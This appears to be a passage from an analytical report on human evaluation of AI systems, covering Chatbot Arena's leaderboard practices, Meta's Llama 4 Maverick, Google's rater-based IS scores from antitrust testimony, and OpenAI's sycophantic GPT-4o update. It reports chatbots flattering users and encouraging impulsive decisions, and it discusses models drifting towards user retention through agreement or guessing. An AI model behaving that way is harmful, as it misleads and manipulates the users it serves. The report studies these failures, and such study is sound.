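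Retiring models can distort the rankings because the formula infers how two models compare from their results against others, which works only if conditions stay similar. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025. A model retired before this change may keep a score it would no longer get, and comparisons inferred from its results become less reliable. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

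By April 2026 the rules also covered differences between tested and released models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from votes collected before the release are preliminary until enough people have voted after it.

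The organisers did not adopt the two recommendations that would have restricted selection most. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every tested variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Readers of the leaderboard therefore cannot tell whether a model was the only one its maker tested or the best of 27.

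### Training on Arena's data

Companies can also train on the conversations they collect from the site. Arena tells voters in its policy that it gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models". Companies that run their own models can record every prompt the site sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

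To measure the effect of such data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. Each copy got the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena. The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
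|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the results do not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. But a correlation across models not trained for the test may not hold for one that was, as Goodhart's law suggests.

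The experiment concerns the fourth route, in which evaluation data become a training signal, so it is not evidence about companies that use votes only to choose among finished models. It is also better evidence of the value of Arena's conversations than of its votes, because the copies learned by imitating example answers. Such training probably helps partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

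Companies can use the votes and prompts to guide their next experiment without training on them. Singh and colleagues note that engineers might adjust the mix of subjects in their training data to match what visitors ask about, or write artificial examples that resemble real prompts. Testing more private variants also gives a company more data. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

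### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download, in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, appeared near the top of Arena's leaderboard. The published abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives its position as second, without naming Meta. Users soon noticed that the ranked model, labeled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one they could download.

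In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised new rules. The later requirement that tested and released models be identical addresses this problem.

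They did not explain how Meta had customised the model. Meta may have chosen it from the private variants, trained it on people's preferences, or done both. Luck alone is unlikely to explain its score. In an example ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source software, the experimental version scores 1067, give or take about 8 points. That puts it four points behind xAI's Grok 3 and six ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

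Votes for the experimental version raised Maverick's reputation, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The episode therefore shows a company using votes to improve a reported score rather than to choose which model to release. If Meta had released the version voters liked, the score would have been accurate and the votes would have had more influence on what people used.

Meta also faced a wider complaint that others could not reproduce its published results. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the discrepancies to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences could make a downloaded model perform worse on some services, but they do not explain why Meta submitted a separate version to Arena.

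In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview as sharply critical of Meta's AI operation. LeCun was about to start his own company, and his remarks were about benchmarks in general, not only Arena, but his account fits what Arena's organisers had said about Maverick nine months earlier.

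### What voters reward besides correctness

A visitor who asks for a proof or a medical explanation often cannot check the answer, but can easily see how long and how neatly formatted it is. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control to separate these features from a model's other strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the odds of a win depend on the style of the two answers as well as on which models wrote them:

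$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s Z_s.$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $Z_s$ is the difference between the two answers in a style feature, and $\gamma_s$ is how much voters reward that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. For length, the difference is a share of the total,

$$Z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B},$$

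so 20 extra words make a large difference to a 20-word answer but hardly any to one of 500 words.

Suppose the cooking company's Model A answers in 150 words and Model B in 300, and they are otherwise equally good. The difference in length divided by the combined length is 150/450, or one third. If $\gamma$ for length were 0.6, this would add 0.2 to the logarithm of B's odds, and B would win 55% of the votes, a 35-point lead on Arena's scale. Style control would attribute that lead to length and give A and B equal scores from the same votes.

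When Li and colleagues applied the method to real votes, length had by far the strongest effect of the features they examined. In the resulting ranking, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with OpenAI's best model for first place.

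Li and colleagues caution that they only observed votes and did not vary the length of answers in an experiment. A longer answer may win because it includes the reasoning that a difficult question needs, in which case style control can penalise a real strength. Style control can also miss other preferences, such as a liking for compliments or a warm tone. These add few words and no headings, so the original features would barely register them.

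Candidates can differ widely in tone, as Meta's private variants did. When Singh and colleagues asked the variants who they were, most gave short answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One with the codename "spider" began an answer with "A refreshingly direct question!" and went on at length about its training. If voters' taste for one manner gave it a correlation of 0.3 with the scores, picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants would raise the expected level of that manner by 0.6 standard deviations.

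Style control reduces the reward for long answers on the adjusted leaderboard, but it adjusts the ranking after people have voted, so a company can still pick the variant that wins the most votes. The company may even have a good reason to do so, since many of its customers may share the voters' tastes.

But Arena's voters are not a representative sample of those customers. Singh and colleagues note that the site attracts many software developers. One public sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that chooses a model by these votes gives the site's visitors more influence over the product than other users have.

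The organisers have since adjusted for other biases in the same way. In 2026 they began turning some chats with a single model into comparisons between two. They found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they corrected for both biases in May 2026.

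### Arena as a business

Arena now earns part of its money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that every major AI lab used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The comparable figure in January was $30 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October.

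These payments could give Arena a reason to please its customers, though it also needs a ranking that people trust. They also show that AI companies will pay for human judgments of their models. Arena says the service helps customers "shape and improve their future products". The public ranking also influences the companies' funding, launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

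Arena no longer measures models only by votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The leaderboard uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file, express disapproval or try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

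Some of these measures had to be revised within months. The agent leaderboard's score for steerability, meaning how well a model responds to correction, originally counted only whether a model fixed mistakes that users pointed out. This gave a model more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and no credit if it got everything right at the start. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to count every turn it could judge. Before then, a company that used this score to choose among candidate models could have picked one that needed more correction.

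## Google Search: what court records show about rater scores

Arena publishes its rankings, but most companies keep their human evaluations private. Google had to explain some of its evaluations in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts that the Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google in 2020, and that the court ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. One dispute at the 2023 trial was whether Google's results were better than those of Microsoft's Bing because Google had more data about what users click on. Both sides needed a measure of quality to argue about this, so witnesses testified in detail about the scores that Google computes from raters' judgments.

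### The rater programme

Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of search quality, described how Google Search works in the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). Google keeps an index of hundreds of billions of documents. When a user types a query, the system retrieves tens of thousands of documents, uses quick calculations to narrow them to several hundred, and ranks those in detail to choose the ten or so that the user sees. The ranking combines several hundred signals, such as the words on a page, the links to it and the clicks it has received.

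At the time of the trial, about 16,000 raters around the world judged these results. They must study the public, 160-page search quality rater guidelines and pass a test on them. Under the guidelines, they mainly judge whether a result is relevant to the query and comes from a reliable source. Raters also carry out side-by-side tests of proposed changes.

Google tells the public that these ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks. It also reported that in 2019 it ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments. At the trial, lawyers questioned Nayak about a chart with higher totals for quality tests, including 616,386 and about 757,000.

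### How Google computes the IS score

The main result of a quality test is the IS score, short for Information Satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. Under cross-examination, in the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for the afternoon of 18 October, Nayak agreed that IS was Google's primary top-level measure of quality. He explained the procedure with an example:

1. Google draws a sample of, say, 15,000 queries from those that users have typed. This is the query set.
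2. Raters judge the current results for all of these queries, and Google combines their judgments into an IS score for the whole set.
3. An engineer with an idea for improving the ranking runs the same queries through a changed version of the system.
4. Google looks up the ratings it already has for the results and sends only the new results to raters.
5. It computes an IS score for the changed version and compares it with the old score.

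Engineers can test a change that only reorders the results without collecting new ratings. They can run these experiments from their own computers with little or no approval, which is why the totals are so high. Side-by-side tests are slower because people have to judge every comparison, so Google runs fewer of them.

The raters don't consider where a result appears on the page. Google adds that afterwards, as Douglas Oard, a computer scientist who testified for the government, explained in the court's *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC Nov 15 2023 Bench Trial* (2023). The version of the score that the experts used, IS4@5, covers the top five positions. The slides for Oard's *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) give the weights as 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. If $r_i$ is the rating of the result in position $i$, and Google divides by the sum of the weights to keep the score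 on the same scale, the score for one query is

$$\text{IS4@5} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i / i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} 1/i}.$$

The first result then counts for 44% of the score, and the fourth and fifth together for 20%. A change that makes the fourth and fifth results each 20 points worse lowers the score by 3.9 points, while the same drop in the first two results lowers it by 13.1 points.

To illustrate the scale, Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the IS score by about half a point. Across 15,000 queries, that is equivalent to 750 queries losing 10 points each.

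Reusing ratings saves time and money but preserves mistakes. If a rater once gave a poor page a high score, every later version of the ranking system that ranks the page highly gets credit for it. In this respect, Google's stored ratings are more like the fixed labels in an image test than the new ratings required for a chatbot's answers.

Half a point is also smaller than the margin of error that statistical theory guarantees. If engineers had fixed 616,386 versions in advance and tested them all on one set of 15,000 queries, Hoeffding's inequality, introduced earlier for reused tests, would guarantee only that every score was within 2.4 points of its true value. Actual comparisons are probably much more precise, because two versions share most of their results and Google uses more than one query set. But Google's engineers use earlier scores to design new versions, and the guarantee doesn't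 cover that.

### How the scores guide engineers

When Google decides whether to launch a change, it considers raters' judgments, experiments on live traffic, and practical matters such as speed and computing capacity. Navboost, a system that learns from users' past clicks, used 18 months of click records, and in 2017 Google considered cutting that to 13. Engineers ran an evaluation on randomly chosen queries, a side-by-side test, and a live experiment that mixed results from the two versions and recorded which ones users clicked. They found no meaningful loss of quality, and Google made the change.

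The scores also help engineers decide what to work on. In a 2022 deposition that Oard quoted, Nayak said they often examine queries with low IS scores to work out what the system is missing. They use comparisons with competitors the same way. In April 2020, Nayak told his boss that Google did very well against Bing in a side-by-side test of COVID-19 queries, and that his team was studying the cases Google had lost.

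Google also sets annual targets for IS and for page quality, a separate measure of how reliable the results are. The plan for 2021 included a goal for emerging markets such as India, Brazil and Nigeria. Nayak called the rater guidelines "our product spec" and a description of what Google wants Search to be. He mostly described the guidelines shaping the ratings, and the ratings shaping the product. His testimony is weaker evidence that ratings lead Google to rewrite the guidelines.

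Google has far more clicks than ratings, but Nayak said that clicks can be "extremely misleading" because people click on sensational headlines even when the pages behind them are poor. When Google makes small improvements in page quality, its live experiments tend to show slightly worse results. He said that if Google simply followed those experiments, it would probably promote clickbait. Raters therefore have the most influence where they disagree with clicks, as Google intends.

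### Ratings as training data

Besides using the ratings for evaluation, Google sometimes used documents with IS scores to train models in its ranking system. Nayak agreed that it did when Kenneth Dintzer, a lawyer for the government, asked him.

One of these models is RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages for a query. Google trains it first on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it on IS data. Nayak said that Google could not train RankBrain on rater data alone. Google also trains RankEmbed BERT on queries and clicks before fine-tuning it on rater data. This model represents queries and documents as points in a mathematical space, and treats documents close to a query as relevant. Fine-tuning moves the points, so a rating of one page for one query can slightly change how the model treats similar pages and queries that no rater has seen.

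Oard's slides list six components that Google trains or tunes with ratings. He adapted the list from an exhibit by Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, so both sides' information comes from the same source.

| Component | What it does | How Google uses ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Applies records of past clicks | Sets some parameters to maximise the IS ratings of the rankings it produces |
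| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top pages | Fine-tunes the model |
| DeepRank | Uses a language model to rank pages | Fine-tunes the model |
| QBST | Memorises information for use in ranking | Trains the way its output enters the ranking |
| Term Weighting | Assigns weights to terms | Trains the way its output enters the ranking |
| RankEmbed BERT | Finds and scores pages close in meaning to the query | Trains the model, together with documents, queries and clicks |

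The entry for Navboost is the most surprising. Navboost was the trial's main example of a system that depends on click data, yet ratings help determine how it uses that data.

Ratings also contribute to simpler parts of the ranking system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) is a trial exhibit with notes of a call between Hyung-Jin Kim, an expert witness and lawyers for Google. According to the notes, engineers design almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank. For most signals, they run a regression, which fits a curve to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels.

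Suppose a signal measures how often the words of a query appear on a page. The regression can estimate how much more relevant raters find a page with five matches than one with two, and at what point further matches stop helping. Engineers can inspect the curve and change it if something goes wrong. A handcrafted signal is easier to understand than a large neural network, but it can depend on ratings just as much.

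Kim was not under oath, and the notes are brief, but they fit Nayak's sworn testimony. The court's 2025 opinion likewise describes the RankEmbed models as relying on search logs and rater scores that Google also uses to measure the quality of its results. The same ratings are therefore both evaluation data and a training signal.

### Google's lead over Bing

The training became an issue at the trial because Fox had used IS scores to compare Google with Bing and find out how much of Google's lead came from its larger supply of user data. Google made a frozen copy of its search engine and retrained the six components in the table with less user data, to imitate Bing's smaller supply. Raters' scores for the results fell by 0.113 points, give or take 0.117. Bing's score was 3.924 points below Google's, give or take 0.328. By Nayak's measure, that gap is almost eight times the effect of removing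 Wikipedia. On these figures, Google's larger supply of user data explained about 3% of its lead.

Oard argued that the effect of user data was larger than 0.113 points and the gap smaller than 3.924. Oard considered the first figure too low partly because Fox had left out some uses of that data. For example, Google had not retrained Glue, a system that uses clicks, scrolling and other behaviour to help decide where images, videos and similar features appear. These features often fill the top positions, while the retraining mainly affected ordinary web results further down the page. The position weights could therefore make a large decline in those results look small.

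Oard described the second criticism as "teaching to the test". Google trained its components on IS ratings and Bing did not, so Google's system had learned what Google's raters reward. It would score well with them even if ordinary users liked both search engines equally. School test scores, described earlier, became inflated in much the same way. Oard compared the problem to a bathroom scale that is always two pounds off. Collecting more ratings would not have removed any advantage Google gained from training.

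If this advantage accounted for 1 of the 3.9 points in Google's measured lead, the real gap would be 2.9 points, and the share explained by user data would rise only from 2.9% to 3.9%. For the share to reach 10%, the real gap would have to be about 1.1 points, so more than two-thirds of the measured lead would have to come from this advantage. "Teaching to the test" could therefore greatly exaggerate Google's lead without weakening Fox's conclusion much, so Oard needed his other criticisms too.

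One of these was that Google sometimes collected Bing's results in a way that put Bing at a disadvantage. In a 2020 comparison, Google's system had the user's location but Bing's did not. When both had it, Bing showed maps and local listings that had been missing before. Fox wrote in a reply report that Google had fixed its earlier problems with crawling Bing's pages (collecting their contents automatically). Google's lawyer put this to Oard during cross-examination, recorded in the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for the afternoon of 15 November. Oard believed Fox meant a different crawling problem. He did not know whether Google had fixed the location problem by the time of Fox's test, and he had no estimate of its effect on the 3.9-point gap.

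Fox's answer about crawling does not address whether training on IS raised Google's score. An exchange with Oard is more relevant. The lawyer asked whether Oard had any reason to expect a larger gap between Google and Bing in rater tests than in experiments on live traffic, and he replied that he had no preconceived notion of which would be larger. His reply is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that the rater score favoured Google, although the lawyer asked about rater tests in general and did not mention training.

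Some of Google's lead was probably real. In 2014 Microsoft ran its own side-by-side comparison of whole pages of results on phones and found Bing far behind. Microsoft had no reason to design a test that favoured Google. But that comparison came eight years before Fox's experiment, so it doesn't show how large the lead was in 2022.

Training on ratings inflates a score less if raters and users share preferences. Google tested for this by studying how changes in IS affected how much people searched. Nayak testified that people used Search more when IS improved, even though nobody had told them about the changes. The size of the effect is not public, but Google's data scientists found a linear relationship and warned that it might not hold for larger changes in IS.

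The study is good evidence that IS measures something users value. It is less useful for judging Oard's argument, because equal gains in IS may not be equally valuable to users. One system might gain a point by finding better pages, and another by learning which pages raters tend to overrate. To tell the two apart, Google would have to check whether usage rises as much when a gain in IS comes from fine-tuning on ratings as when an equal gain comes from other changes.

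### What raters miss

Google's employees knew that raters judge several kinds of queries poorly. Oard quoted a 2018 document warning that raters may not understand technical queries and cannot accurately judge how popular something is. A 2021 document reported that raters sometimes undervalue recent pages because they pay too little attention to freshness or don't know when the user searched. In a 2019 presentation, engineers noted that users may have years of experience with a topic, while a rater has a few minutes to grasp it. They concluded that a system with excellent scores "may not impress users".

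Nayak accepted that this could happen, but defended the use of non-experts. Dintzer had asked him about a search for how to hang a 500-pound picture. Someone who has done it before may want advanced advice that a rater cannot assess. Nayak answered that raters are supposed to imagine a typical user, who has probably never hung such a picture and would want the steps explained. That is reasonable for common queries, but it works less well for technical queries that only specialists make, since the typical user is then a specialist.

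Google's tests also left out desktop computers. Fox testified that the company had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments with the mobile layout. Yet an internal document from 2020 described Google as comparable to Bing on desktop. A test that uses only mobile pages cannot detect an improvement that appears only on a larger screen, and it may exaggerate Google's lead on desktop.

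These blind spots can affect the ranking system because many raters share them. Suppose a change brings in more recent pages for 5% of queries, and raters score the new results 10 points lower than users would. The measured IS score is then half a point too low. If the change actually improves quality by 0.4 points, the test shows a loss of 0.1, and the engineer may drop a good idea. When Google trains a model on the same ratings, the model can learn directly to undervalue recent pages.

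An internal newsletter described DeepRank as having enough capacity to learn the common sense and understanding of language that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not the much larger body of knowledge needed to represent users' preferences. The remark was mainly about the limits of the model's size, but it also distinguishes between learning what raters value and learning what users value.

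Other data can correct some of these errors. A system called Instant Glue uses clicks and other behaviour from the previous 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes. A 2018 document gives the example of searches for "nice pictures" on the day of an attack in Nice, France. On most days, people who search for this probably want attractive images, but on that day most wanted news. Instant Glue could detect the change and remove the block of images long before Google collected new ratings. Clicks also provide evidence of popularity, which raters can't judge well.

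A 2021 document told engineers to treat the IS4 score as an approximation of value to users and to look for support from other measures. These precautions make it harder to tell how many of the raters' errors reach the public. The documents establish that the errors exist and that Google trains on ratings that can contain them, but hundreds of other signals may greatly weaken any bias in those ratings.

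### How publishers respond

The guidelines can also change search results by influencing what publishers put online. Nayak said Google publishes them mainly for transparency, but added that they give webmasters "a lot of guidance" on the kinds of pages Google thinks will serve its users. A publisher can follow that guidance even if no rater ever sees its site.

Publishers have a strong incentive to write what they think Google will reward. Kim's call notes describe content farms, companies that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. About 17 years before the 2025 call, these had become such a problem that Google set up a team to identify authoritative sources. The content farms are evidence that publishers write for Google's ranking system, but only indirect evidence about the guidelines, which describe what Google wants to reward, not how the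 system recognises it.

A publisher who does study the guidelines can improve its pages or only make them look more trustworthy. A health website could hire a doctor to check its articles, which would make them more reliable. Or it could add a doctor's photograph and credentials without changing the text. A rater with a few minutes for each page may not notice the difference, and a model trained on that rater's judgments might learn to rank pages higher for having the photograph. The guidelines would then have changed both the website and the ranking system without benefiting users.

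### One rating and the whole system

The testimony supports Google's position that a harsh rater does not push a page down the results. If a new rating lowered the score for one query from 100 to 0, the IS score for a set of 15,000 queries would fall by less than 0.01 points. A rating that Google uses for training is one of a great many, so its effect on the rated page is likely to be tiny, though perhaps not zero. Google's statement that ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks is therefore accurate for a website owner's purposes, although training on a rating is arguably a fairly direct use of it.

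Ratings do shape the ranking system as a whole. Google uses them to compare versions, find weaknesses and set annual goals, and it trains several of its most important models on them. If thousands of raters began to prefer longer pages, versions that favoured length would score higher, and retrained models would favour it too. Many long pages would move up, although no single rating would have moved any of them. Google has not publicly denied this kind of influence, but readers can easily mistake a statement about individual pages for one about the whole system.

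How much rater scores influence Google Search is unknown. Clicks, links and the text of web pages supply far more data than raters do, and Google has not published a test that removed ratings from both training and evaluation. Such a test would be hard to run because Google would need another way to tell whether the results had become worse.

The evidence also concerns only Search. Google makes a similar statement about the raters who assess Gemini, but Nayak testified that Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, was not part of its search systems. Google could handle Gemini's ratings differently, so the testimony about Navboost and RankBrain does not prove that Google trains Gemini on scores collected for testing.

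## Launch decisions at chatbot companies

The most detailed public account of how people's judgments affected a chatbot launch is a post-mortem that OpenAI published because the launch went wrong. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published the post-mortem soon afterwards.

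### How OpenAI approved the update

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch, with these results for the April update:

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on stored test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
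| Expert testing | Experienced model designers try out the model at length | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed to a test with users |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

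*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests that followed, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

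The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, however, that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since extravagant praise is both a form of sycophancy and a matter of tone.

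According to both accounts, OpenAI weighed some experts' doubts about HH against its good test results, and launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Users began complaining almost immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, called GG, dated from late March and was itself rather sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company did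 not want to lose those gains.

### Selection and training in the same launch

The decision to launch HH was a case of selection, since users' reactions in the A/B test determined which model hundreds of millions of people received. It was not a failure of human evaluation as such, because the experts' doubts were human judgments too. When the two kinds of evaluation disagreed, OpenAI followed the A/B test, which gave numerical results.

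However, users' reactions had also influenced HH during training. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up feedback, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams investigating HH blamed its training for giving too much weight to conversations that users liked.

Training on users' preferences probably began well before April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching the company's models. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli quoted further passages of the article, in which people involved in the training said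 that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe.

The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it recorded thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, the same kinds of reaction that OpenAI had used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their reactions learns to flatter, and then does well when other users judge it in a test. Oard objected to Google's comparison with Bing on similar grounds.

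A rough calculation suggests that the choice among finalists made HH only slightly more flattering. If the "handful" was five versions, and flattery had a correlation of 0.3 with success in the A/B test, HH would be expected to be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the average finalist. This is because the best of five independent draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.3 × 1.16 is about 0.35. If OpenAI had trained all five on the same feedback, most of the flattery was probably present in all of them before any user tried one.

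The choice between launching HH and keeping GG could have had a much larger effect, because launching HH exposed the public to the whole difference between the two versions. Neither account includes the measurements needed to separate these influences. OpenAI would have to run the same sycophancy test on GG, HH and the rejected finalists. If the finalists were nearly as sycophantic as HH, training accounts for most of the change and the A/B comparison among them hardly mattered. If most of them resembled GG, the users' preference for HH was responsible.

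The system prompt and the chatbot's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the fix. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the later one included instructions to be honest and avoid flattery. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

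Another reason offline tests may miss such problems is that the model usually answers stored questions without any memory of a user. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini put test questions to their own chatbots. They concluded that standard offline tests fail to capture how the models behave once they adapt to a person.

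The episode is weaker evidence about paid raters, because the people who approved HH were users judging replies to their own messages. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A rater has less reason to enjoy hearing that a stranger's business plan is brilliant. Raters may still share other tastes with users, such as a liking for warmth or length, and these could bias their ratings.

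### Whether A/B tests favour models that retain users

OpenAI's users were more likely to return to HH, which the company could reasonably have taken as a sign of a better product. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that if companies keep approving updates on this basis, their models may become good at retaining users even if nobody trains them to.

Chatbots change often. Paleka counted five announced updates that affected his use of ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes that month to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Any change can have side effects, since even a new line in the system prompt alters how the model handles every message. Companies therefore run A/B tests and release an update to everyone only if the measurements look good. Paleka expects the main measurements to be retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less closely tied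 to revenue.

If updates affect retention more or less at random, keeping the ones that raise it is a form of evolution. Paleka also compares this process to a simple kind of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, where only rewarded changes take effect. A model can retain people by becoming more useful, but that is difficult. It could also agree with everything they say, end each answer with another question, encourage them to treat it as a friend, or guess when it doesn't have an answer so that they don't try a competitor. It might also recommend paying to upgrade for a feature that another product offers for free.

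Paleka concedes that the pressure is weak. Each test supplies at most one bit of information, whether to accept or reject an update, and he did not think such tests had shaped models much so far. But small effects can accumulate, as the earlier calculation for repeated selection showed. Suppose that each proposed update randomly makes a model more or less flattering, that this change has a correlation of 0.3 with the change in retention, and that the company accepts every update that raises retention. It will accept about half of them. In an accepted update, retention rises by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, so flattery rises by an average of 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 standard deviations. After 100 proposals and 50 acceptances, flattery has risen by about 12 times the typical effect of one update, give or take 7, even though no single test would have looked suspicious.

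Those numbers are based on the assumptions that retention alone determines what launches, that the test measures retention perfectly, and that nobody corrects the drift. OpenAI's own statements give the first assumption some support. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denied measuring success by time spent or clicks, but said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that return rates had become an important measure by the time of the HH launch. In October 2025, a memo to all staff set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

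Lambert offers contrary evidence. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, and wrote that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They had more urgent problems, such as deciding what a model should refuse to discuss. He thinks OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic through an error in training and evaluation, not on purpose. He may well be right about the trainers' motives, but Paleka's argument does not depend on them, because the people who approve an update may look at retention even if the people who trained it never do.

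Some evidence also links retention to flattery. Users preferred HH to its rivals and were more likely to return to it daily. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had brought a "'wow' bump" in daily users. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This result does not establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but it undermines the idea that frequent use is a reliable sign of benefit.

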